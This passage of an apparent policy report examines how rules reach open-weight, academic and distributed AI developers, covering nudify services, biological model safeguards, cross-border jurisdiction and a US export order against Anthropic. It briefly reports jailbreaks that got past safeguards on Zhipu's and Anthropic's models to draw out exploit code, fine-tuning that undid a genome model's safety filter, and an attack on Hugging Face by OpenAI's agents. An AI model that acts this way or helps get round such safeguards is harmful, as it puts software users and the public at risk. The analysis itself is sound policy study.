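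Lambert gives an example of why finding a software flaw does not immediately lead to harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. Such steps give defenders time, although AI agents may learn to carry out more of them.

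Some dangers have little to do with open release. Anthropic worries that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. It considers open weights irrelevant to this concern because the most dangerous model may be one that a country trains in secret and gives only to its army, which a ban on open models would not prevent.

A complete ban would also be hard to carry out because people can copy weights like any other file. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether governments could implement one at all. Export controls have a similar weakness. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can work only at the right chokepoints.

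Several proposals therefore fall between a ban and unrestricted release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which access depends on the risk. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines, the company behind the open model Inkling, sets out two questions to ask before a release: whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. It proposes releasing models in stages and helping defenders prepare. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which Moonshot managed only to a small extent. Hedlin wants the US government to make developing safer open models a national priority, so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones.

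A safer alternative would help businesses that want a trustworthy model, but an attacker could keep using the least restricted model available. Limits on open release would therefore have to cover nearly every developer that can build a highly capable model, and most of the leading developers of open models are Chinese.

China may limit access to its models for its own reasons. The Wire China (2026) cites a Reuters report that the country's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as banning public release. In October 2026 the government announced draft export controls. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats them as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models and considers what this would mean for countries that want control over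 their own AI. Such countries could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded but might not get later ones. They would then have to build their own, find another open developer, or rent access from one of the few companies with a closed model.

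## Can rules reach very small, academic and distributed developers?

Open models let people with little money build AI products, and frontier laws do not cover most of these people. Other rules apply to some of them. The EU has banned "nudify" services of any size since 2 December 2026, although nine of the ten most-visited ones were still online that day. University researchers who build AI models for biology have few binding duties, and only about 3% of such models have documented safeguards. Groups that train a model together over the internet have used roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest company runs, far below American compute thresholds.

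### How small teams build nudify services

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image or sexual video without that person's consent. Most targets are women and girls.

The operators of "nudify" tools rarely need to train a model from scratch. They typically build on an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the London research institute ISD. People can then customise the generator with low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. ISD cites researchers who found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable adaptations made to reproduce real people's likenesses. KQED reports that San Francisco's city attorney, who sued several of these services, also says they adapt open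 models.

In March 2026 ISD found 181 websites that offered such tools. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, though this figure probably counts people once for each site they visit. There are fewer operators than sites. When ISD examined 28 of the sites closely, it found at least 12 groups of web domains that seemed to share an operator.

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 apps on Google's store and 48 on Apple's that could undress people in photos. techyes' *Nudify apps ttp report google apple app stores* puts their downloads at more than 705 million. Some of these apps probably have other uses, so the figure greatly overstates how many people wanted fake nudes.

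Some makers have no website or app. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, identified 61 active providers who made images at other users' request, for money or recognition.

### What the EU ban has achieved so far

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans anyone from selling, launching or using an AI system in the EU that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers a two-person team as well as a large company.

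These services are also fairly easy to detect, because they need customers and therefore advertise. Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family.

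Most of the sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has consented. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test shows how little the sites filter, but not what they would do with a photo of a real person who had refused consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real images that people have donated for this purpose, with legal protection.

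One day is too short a time to judge the EU's ban on AI 'nudification', and some authorities are not ready to enforce it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that Ireland's AI office is five months old. Austria has not named an authority, according to a press release from the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to stop these services from spreading through their app stores, search results and social networks.

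The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. A service with €2 million in turnover would therefore pay at most €140,000, less than four weeks of revenue. This rule protects honest start-ups, but also small companies whose whole business is illegal. An order to shut down would hurt those companies more, but the authorities would first have to find the people responsible. ISD found that the owners of 80% of the domains had hidden their names in the public register.

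The ban is also less useful against someone who runs an open model at home, because the AI Act generally exempts purely personal use, leaving such cases to ordinary criminal law. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that EU rules should cover the misuse of open-weight models and websites that direct people to nudify tools. Their audit found that one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in sexual deepfakes or was linked to them online. Most of the harm occurred on small sites, often based offshore, but the EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest services.

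### How often nudify services return

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* reported that ten sites had closed or become inaccessible in California, and that one company had settled. A site that blocks Californians can still serve everyone else. The city also kept finding new defendants, and by February 2026 the case covered the operators of 22 services, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

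Demand did not fall during the first year of the case. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best-known services had more than doubled its monthly traffic. Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, so these figures do not show that it failed.

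The clearest evidence on returning services comes from advertising. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 ads on Meta's platforms, of which 5,909 (52%) came from repeat domains or publishers. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads. Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes 20 Facebook pages that advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical websites. An operator with several domains loses little when a platform blocks one.

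App stores have had more success, though only after repeated complaints. Apple removed 28 apps after the January report and later restored two. Tech Transparency Project's follow-up investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, found that about 40% of the top apps in searches for terms such as "nudify" could still undress women. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. ISD could still find such apps easily in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

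A site can also close for good when it loses a service provider. MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing fake pornography, had more than 650,000 users. It shut down in May 2025 after a provider permanently cut it off and it lost data. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) treats the case as evidence of how much these sites depend on ordinary internet companies.

### Safeguards on biological models

Biological AI models learn from data such as protein sequences and genomes. Scientists use them to design drugs, vaccines and enzymes, but some models could help a skilled person modify a pathogen or design a toxin. Universities build most of the published models.

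*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes Epoch AI's first survey of more than 360 biological AI models, about 3% of which had any safeguards. Epoch AI's newer survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, of which 3.2% had safeguards. Safeguards here include filtering dangerous outputs, restricting access, and removing dangerous sequences from the training data.

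The survey's finding that 3.2% of models had safeguards overstates how careful the field is, because it includes general-purpose frontier models such as GPT-5.2. Of these frontier models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the others. The percentages imply that about 38 models had safeguards, only about 17 of them built specifically for biology. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented risk assessment.

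Epoch AI used language models to extract this information from papers, then checked by hand every model reported to have safeguards. This check would catch false reports of safeguards but not safeguards that the extraction missed, so the true share could be somewhat higher, though probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

The number of dangerous models without safeguards matters more than the low overall share of models that have them, since a model that predicts how well an enzyme works may not need any. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools and rated 13 as having high potential for misuse. Eight of those 13 were fully open. Experts judged what the tools might enable, but nobody showed that a criminal could build a weapon with them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues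 that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do.

Safeguards may also fail once a model's weights are public. The Arc Institute, an American non-profit, removed viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data of Evo 2, its 40-billion-parameter genome model. In 2025, James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues partly reversed the effect of this filter by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 human viruses. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to recognise coronavirus mutations that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

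General-purpose AI may make specialised tools more dangerous by making them easier to use. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that an agent can choose a suitable tool, operate it and interpret the results for someone without the training. An agent may also help people replicate tools that are not publicly available. A frontier company's safeguards can block some of this help, but not if the user has an open-weight agent.

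### Which rules apply to biology researchers

The main weakness of the rules is their limited coverage. The American frontier laws apply only to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for biology-specific models range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the EU's guidelines, a protein model that cannot produce text, speech, images or video is also unlikely to count as general-purpose. Even if it did, the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

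President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold (Peppin et al., 2025). President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered the largest biological models but few of the smaller ones. Epoch AI considers data a more important constraint than compute in biology, so a small model trained on the right data might be more dangerous than a large one.

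In March 2024, more than 90 protein scientists published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, and others signed later. They promised to assess the risks of their models, to report concerning research, and to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. The promise about DNA is the easiest to check because laboratories have invoices for their purchases. Someone with bad intentions would not sign, and the signatories did not set up an inspector or a penalty.

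Academic papers make it easy to see that a model exists, and often how its authors built it. They are less useful for detecting a broken promise to assess risks, because a team that did no assessment usually doesn't mention it. Models that drug companies use internally may never appear in a paper. Universities can discipline staff and funders can withdraw grants, but few of either have rules on AI safeguards to enforce.

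### The scientific case for openness

Scientists need access to a model to check its results. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, its system for predicting the structure of biological molecules, without releasing the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and the company released the code for academic use that November. Researchers in this field may face more pressure from colleagues for withholding a model than for releasing one without safeguards.

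Openness also saves a lot of work. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 are fine-tuned versions of existing models, and 58 of these are based on one family of protein models, ESM-2. A small laboratory that studies a neglected disease could rarely afford to train such a model itself. If the makers of widely used base models restricted them heavily, many harmless projects would stop.

Developers can also restrict access partially, such as by releasing a model's code and weights but withholding data on dangerous viruses, or by giving access to the riskiest models only to researchers with a known employer. Only 3.8% of the models in the survey were available solely through an API. Controlled access has drawbacks for science, because someone has to judge the applications and researchers at poorer or less well-known institutions may find it harder to get approval.

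### How groups train a model over the internet

Developers normally train a large model on chips in one place or in a few closely connected data centres. After every training step, the chips share their gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. At two bytes per number, one set of gradients for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 160 seconds, which is often longer than the training step.

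Distributed training reduces this communication. A common method works as follows:

1. Each participant downloads the same copy of the model and receives a different part of the training data.
2. The participant trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, for example 100.
3. It calculates how much each weight has changed, compresses these changes and sends them to the others.
4. Software averages everyone's changes and applies the result to the shared model.
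5. All participants download the new version and start again.

If participants communicate only once every 100 steps and use one byte per number, each exchange takes 80 seconds, or an average of 0.8 seconds per step, which is 200 times less than before. Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that one such method, DiLoCo, running on eight groups of chips, could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

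Open projects also have to deal with participants who submit useless or harmful changes. The organisers can test whether each contribution improves the model and reject those that don't.

Prime Intellect, a San Francisco start-up, used this approach to train INTELLECT-1 in late 2024. Thirty contributors supplied computers on three continents, with up to 14 sites working at once. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was much larger, and anyone with suitable hardware could join the training through a cryptocurrency network that paid participants. Its developers described it as the largest run of its kind at the time. The table's compute figures for both models come from the formula C = 6ND, and the Grok-3 figure is Epoch AI's estimate.

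| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.5% |
| Grok-3 | Not published | Not published | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |

Grok-3 used almost a thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B and came out a year earlier. The compute used in the largest distributed training run grew about eightfold in 16 months. At that rate, a distributed run would reach the American threshold in the second half of 2029, although two models are a poor basis for a forecast. Participants also need expensive hardware. Each site in the INTELLECT-1 run had eight data-centre chips, far beyond a typical hobbyist's home computer.

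### Who is the developer of a distributed model?

Suppose 100 participants contributed equally to a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each would have supplied 1.2 × 10²⁴, about 1% of the threshold in the American laws, so none would be a frontier developer on its own. New York and Illinois could treat them as a group acting together. California could argue that the organiser started the run and carried it out on the participants' computers. No court has decided such a case.

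Even then, a group without $500 million in revenue would have only the lighter duties, so the revenue test would probably matter more than who the developer was.

The EU's rules fit this situation better. They define a provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. The Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider. Covenant-72B can generate text and used more than 10²³ FLOP in training. If its developers make it available in the EU, it probably counts as a general-purpose model and could qualify for the lighter duties on open models.

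An open project is easy to detect because it has to recruit participants. A secret one would be harder to find than an ordinary training run of the same size, since each cloud company would see only a small customer. The consequences of a breach would depend on the organiser. Prime Intellect has an office and employees, whereas a network of anonymous participants might have neither. A court could order the organiser to stop, but every participant would still have a recent copy of the model.

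### Would heavy duties drive small developers out?

Many people would say that small developers pose little catastrophic risk and that duties designed for frontier developers would force them to stop developing models. If a safety framework, risk assessments and an audit cost $300,000 a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.006% of it on compliance, a company with $50 million would spend 0.6%, and a university laboratory with a $1 million grant would spend 30%. The laboratory would probably stop releasing models, or stop building them.

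European legislators have already responded to this concern. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the regulation that banned nudify systems also simplified documentation for small and medium-sized companies and delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. In the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, legislators acknowledge that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. They could ease paperwork and ban nudify systems in the same law because banning a harmful product places very little burden on other developers.

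The claim about low risk is reasonable for distributed training today, since companies and their customers already have far more capable models. Nudify services can seriously harm each person they target without posing a catastrophic risk, which is a good reason for a separate law with no size threshold. The claim is weakest for biology, where a small team could use little compute to build a model that helps cause a disaster.

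Regulators could limit the burden in biology by choosing which models to test according to what they do. If an outside misuse test cost $50,000, testing all of the roughly 1,170 biology-specific models in Epoch AI's survey would cost about $59 million. Testing the most worrying 5% would cost about $3 million, which a government or research funder could pay instead of the laboratories. Somebody would have to decide which models belonged in that 5%, and would make mistakes, but the experts who assessed the 57 leading tools have shown that a first sorting is possible. Most researchers would then only have to describe their model accurately.

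## Do one country's rules bind developers in another?

A country can write rules for foreign developers, but it can enforce them only if it can reach their staff, money, customers or suppliers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Yet when a Berlin regulator tried to remove DeepSeek's app for breaking European privacy law, the regulator had to rely on Apple and Google because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. Governments have far more power over companies at home. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all users worldwide.

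### Three grounds for jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make and enforce rules. A state usually claims jurisdiction over an AI developer because the developer is on its territory, offers a model to people there, or has made a model that causes harm there.

A state has the most power over a developer on its own territory. California could subpoena OpenAI and sue it in a local court because the company is headquartered in San Francisco. A country where a foreign company sells its model has less power, because the company can avoid its rules by leaving that market. A victim's country often has little practical power if the harm is its only connection with the developer.

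Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells access to a chatbot in France and also publishes the model's weights. Someone in Brazil removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a hospital in Texas.

| Country | Why its law could apply | Whom it could reach directly |
|---|---|---|
| China | The developer is there | The developer |
| France | The developer sells its chatbot there | The developer's French customers and any French office |
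| United States | The harm occurred there | The developer or attacker, but only through staff, money or business in the US |
| Brazil | The attacker is there | The attacker |

All four countries could claim authority, but the country where the victim is may have the least direct power. A state can normally make arrests or seize money only on its own territory, so American prosecutors would need help from Brazil or China.

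### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A provider from outside the EU must first appoint an EU representative, who keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open models do not need a representative unless their models pose systemic risk.

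This system works best against companies that earn a lot of money in Europe. OpenAI and Google have offices and paying customers there, so they can't easily ignore a fine. If a provider had no European office or bank account, the European Commission could still order it to withdraw a model, but app stores, cloud companies and business customers would have to put the order into effect.

Nobody has yet tested these powers on a developer that refuses to cooperate. The closest example is the dispute over DeepSeek's app, which concerned privacy rather than AI safety.

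### The action against DeepSeek

Italy banned DeepSeek's chatbot at the end of January 2025. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, required the company to have a representative in the EU, but DeepSeek did not appoint one until late May, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

On 27 June, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' personal data to China. DeepSeek had no branch in the EU, but the GDPR still applied because the app was available in German and aimed at users in Germany (The Decoder, *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores*).

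The commissioner, a European regulator, concluded that the app broke the law and notified Google under the Digital Services Act. The act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must review the notice but makes its own decision. Google, an American company, refused to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

The regulator's legal argument may also have been weaker than it needed to be. IAPP distinguishes between a European company that sends data to China and a Chinese company that collects it directly from users. The GDPR's rules on international transfers may not apply to direct collection. Other duties clearly apply, such as keeping the data secure and telling users what happens to it.

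*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) concludes from the many investigations of DeepSeek that companies rarely succeed by denying a regulator's jurisdiction, and that the duty to appoint a representative gives regulators important leverage. But enforcement abroad has limits when a company doesn't prioritize access to the market, because exclusion is a weak threat to a developer that expects to earn little there.

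Removing the app also would not have affected DeepSeek's published weights, which a German company can run on its own computers without sending data to China. That largely solves the privacy problem, but it leaves the company responsible for any safeguards the model lacks.

### What Chinese developers must do at home

China reviews AI services before release more strictly than the United States does, though people who oppose American safety rules often say that China's developers have none. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, trace China's binding rules to 2021, when it began to regulate recommendation algorithms. It added rules on synthetic media in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023.

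A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing number, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. The company is responsible for its model's outputs and training data, and the regulator can fine it or suspend its service.

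| | China | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Offering a service to the public | Placing a model on the market, with more duties from 10²⁵ FLOP | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Official review required before release | Yes | No | No |
| Main concerns | Content, labelling and public order | Systemic risk, rights and copyright | Catastrophic risk |

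Chinese rules cover smaller models than the American ones do, but they mostly address different dangers. The 2023 measures, for example, require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a model can meet that requirement and still help a hacker. Zhipu is subject to these rules, yet simple techniques got past the safeguards of its GLM-5.3 in most of the simulated attacks that Anthropic's researchers tried.

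Graylin and Rosenwasser compare seven areas of AI policy and rate China's rules as "enforced" in all of them, the EU's in three and the United States' in none. This comparison overrates China on safety, because the areas include welfare policy and the location of data centres. The rating of the United States is also harsh, since Graylin and Rosenwasser describe California's SB 53 as in force but rate the American rules on frontier models as "phasing in".

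The 2023 measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover someone who downloads a Chinese model in Canada, so China's strictest review does not protect foreign users of its open models.

Chinese developers have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drafted by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to red-team their models and to give staff responsibility for safety. These promises resemble the Western ones, but the Seoul pledge also set a deadline for publishing a safety framework.

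### The American order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

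The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

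It is unclear how much danger the order prevented. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, a foreign attacker who lost access to Fable could have used another model instead. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. A failure that exposes one minor ability may also be a warning of worse ones. The government has not published its own assessment.

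Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that officials had acted on their evaluation of the risks. He also said that such letters do not need approval from other departments, which normally review licence applications (S&P Global (2026)).

The episode shows how quickly a government can control a domestic company that runs its own models. SB 53 allows a fine of $1 million per violation after a lawsuit, whereas the Commerce Department took a product off the market in a day without going to court first. The shutdown lasted about 19 days. For an established product with steady sales, that would cost the company about 5% of the product's yearly revenue, less whatever customers spent on its other models.

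But a government can have power over a company without setting a safety norm for it to follow. No published standard existed for how well a model must resist such techniques, so Anthropic had not broken one. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Other developers could learn from the letter that the government might intervene, but not what they had to do to avoid it.

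The order also put pressure on companies to join the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. OpenAI had already given officials an early look at its GPT-5.6 models and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners. The threat makes the scheme more likely to work, but it leaves companies less free to refuse than "voluntary" implies.

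### Whether access to a model is an export

The department's legal argument was new. American export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. If an American engineer shows a foreign colleague the secret design of a missile part, for example, that is a "deemed export". The question is whether answering someone's prompt releases the model in the same sense.

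Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export, because a user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as a release. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside the rules. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had it.

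The government's best reply is that a foreign company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version, which is difficult but possible. The rules, however, do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also questioned this "significant new application" of the Commerce Department's powers. If the courts reject the legal theory behind the order, the government would need a new law to repeat it. Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach, in which the department publishes the technical features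 that make a model subject to control. Every developer could then check its models in advance.

### What export controls can do about published weights

The order worked because Anthropic kept the weights on machines it controlled. It would not have worked if Anthropic had published them on 9 June, three days before the letter arrived.

Export controls can help at earlier stages. A government can stop domestic developers from sending unpublished weights abroad, restrict the sale of chips that foreign developers need, and try to control models made in other countries. A January 2025 rule from the Biden administration did all three. It covered closed weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including some produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

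That rule exempted published weights, so the most restricted models were the ones whose developers still controlled them. The forum post *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption because it left most open development outside the system. The exemption is easier to defend for weights already on the internet, where a licence requirement would do little except burden law-abiding users, than for a model that a company has finished but not yet released. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

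A government could require developers to get a licence before first publishing a model's weights. Just Security's *Blanket Bans on Software Exports* objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. A licensing requirement may also conflict with the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

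An American licence would not bind a developer in Beijing, and Chinese open models are already popular. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software to many AI models, were Chinese and open-weight (Hall, 2026, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since many businesses buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the ranking shows that software developers have alternatives to American models.

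When Hugging Face, an American company, investigated the attack on it by OpenAI's agents, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting similar abilities.

Some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models directly, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that duties to reduce risk should still apply to open models. The United States could impose such duties on American companies that host or sell a Chinese model, but it could not make the original developer retrain the model.

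Chip controls are different because nobody can download a chip. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap despite three years of restrictions. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude from this that chip controls have failed too, but the gap might have narrowed faster without them. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

### The dispute between Washington and the states

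A similar problem arises between US states, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each one. A strict law in California can therefore affect what people in Texas can use. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a rule called preemption. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that would do this. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it.

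President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court, for example by arguing that a state is unconstitutionally regulating trade between states. He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not repeal state laws, and SB 53 took effect a few weeks later. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

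The latest proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that has not been formally introduced. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the act would create a federal framework and block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If it became law in mid-2027, it could suspend the audits that Illinois plans to require from January 2028. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably be safer, because it relies on general laws about business practices and public nuisance.

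Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This is a weak complaint about the frontier laws passed so far, since New York and Illinois copied California's main definitions. But it could soon become stronger, because in December California legislators introduced one bill that would let a state agency suspend a frontier model's training or release, and another that would let it limit the computing power used for frontier research. These decisions would affect people in every state, and most of those people cannot vote in California.

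A federal law that preempts state laws but imposes equal or stronger duties would protect the whole country and end disputes over which state can regulate whom. If the federal law were weak, preemption would remove the only binding American rules written for frontier developers. CSIS recommends letting the states continue to experiment and using the results to write the federal law.

### Do strict rules make developers leave?

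Companies often warn that strict rules will make them move away or withhold products. Moving the head office lets a company escape a law that applies only to local developers, but not one that applies to everyone who sells in the market. The EU's AI Act is the second kind, so a company can avoid it only by withholding its products from European customers.

Some companies have withheld products. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after the privacy regulator intervened, and restored it about four weeks later with better privacy notices and an age check. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next image-processing Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for those models, released that September, excluded users based there. Both disputes were mainly about personal data, so they are only indirect evidence about safety rules.

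There is less evidence that developers relocate. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco eleven months after SB 53 took effect, but SB 53 requires little, so this does not show how they would respond to a much stricter law. Europe has had few frontier developers since before the AI Act. Some people blame regulation for the shortage, but Graylin and Rosenwasser also point to a lack of investment.

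A simple calculation suggests which companies would withdraw. A company that cares only about money will stay if

profit from the market > cost of compliance + expected penalty

A hypothetical company has $20 billion in worldwide revenue and a 25% profit margin. Compliance in the EU costs it $20 million a year, and it estimates a 10% chance each year of being fined 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million. Its expected cost is therefore $80 million a year.

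| Share of revenue from the EU | Yearly profit from the EU | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | $80 million | Stay |
| 1% | $50 million | $80 million | Withdraw |

The company with a large European business stays even if the rules are expensive. The company with a small European business leaves, because the EU bases the maximum fine on worldwide revenue. If it instead complied more carefully and reduced the chance of a fine to 4%, its expected cost would be $44 million and it would stay. Clear rules make careful compliance easier, so they can keep companies in a market even when the fines are high.

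China's experience also counts against the simplest form of the claim. Its developers must pass a review before they serve the public, and hundreds have done so while becoming more competitive. But most depend on the Chinese market, so they are less free to leave it than an American company is to avoid Europe.

Unpredictable intervention may drive customers away. The day after Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download and run it in any country. Sakana, a Japanese company, promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order. The order may explain the advertising, but Zhipu must have trained its model well before the order. Nobody has measured how many customers Anthropic lost permanently.

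### What Trump and Xi agreed

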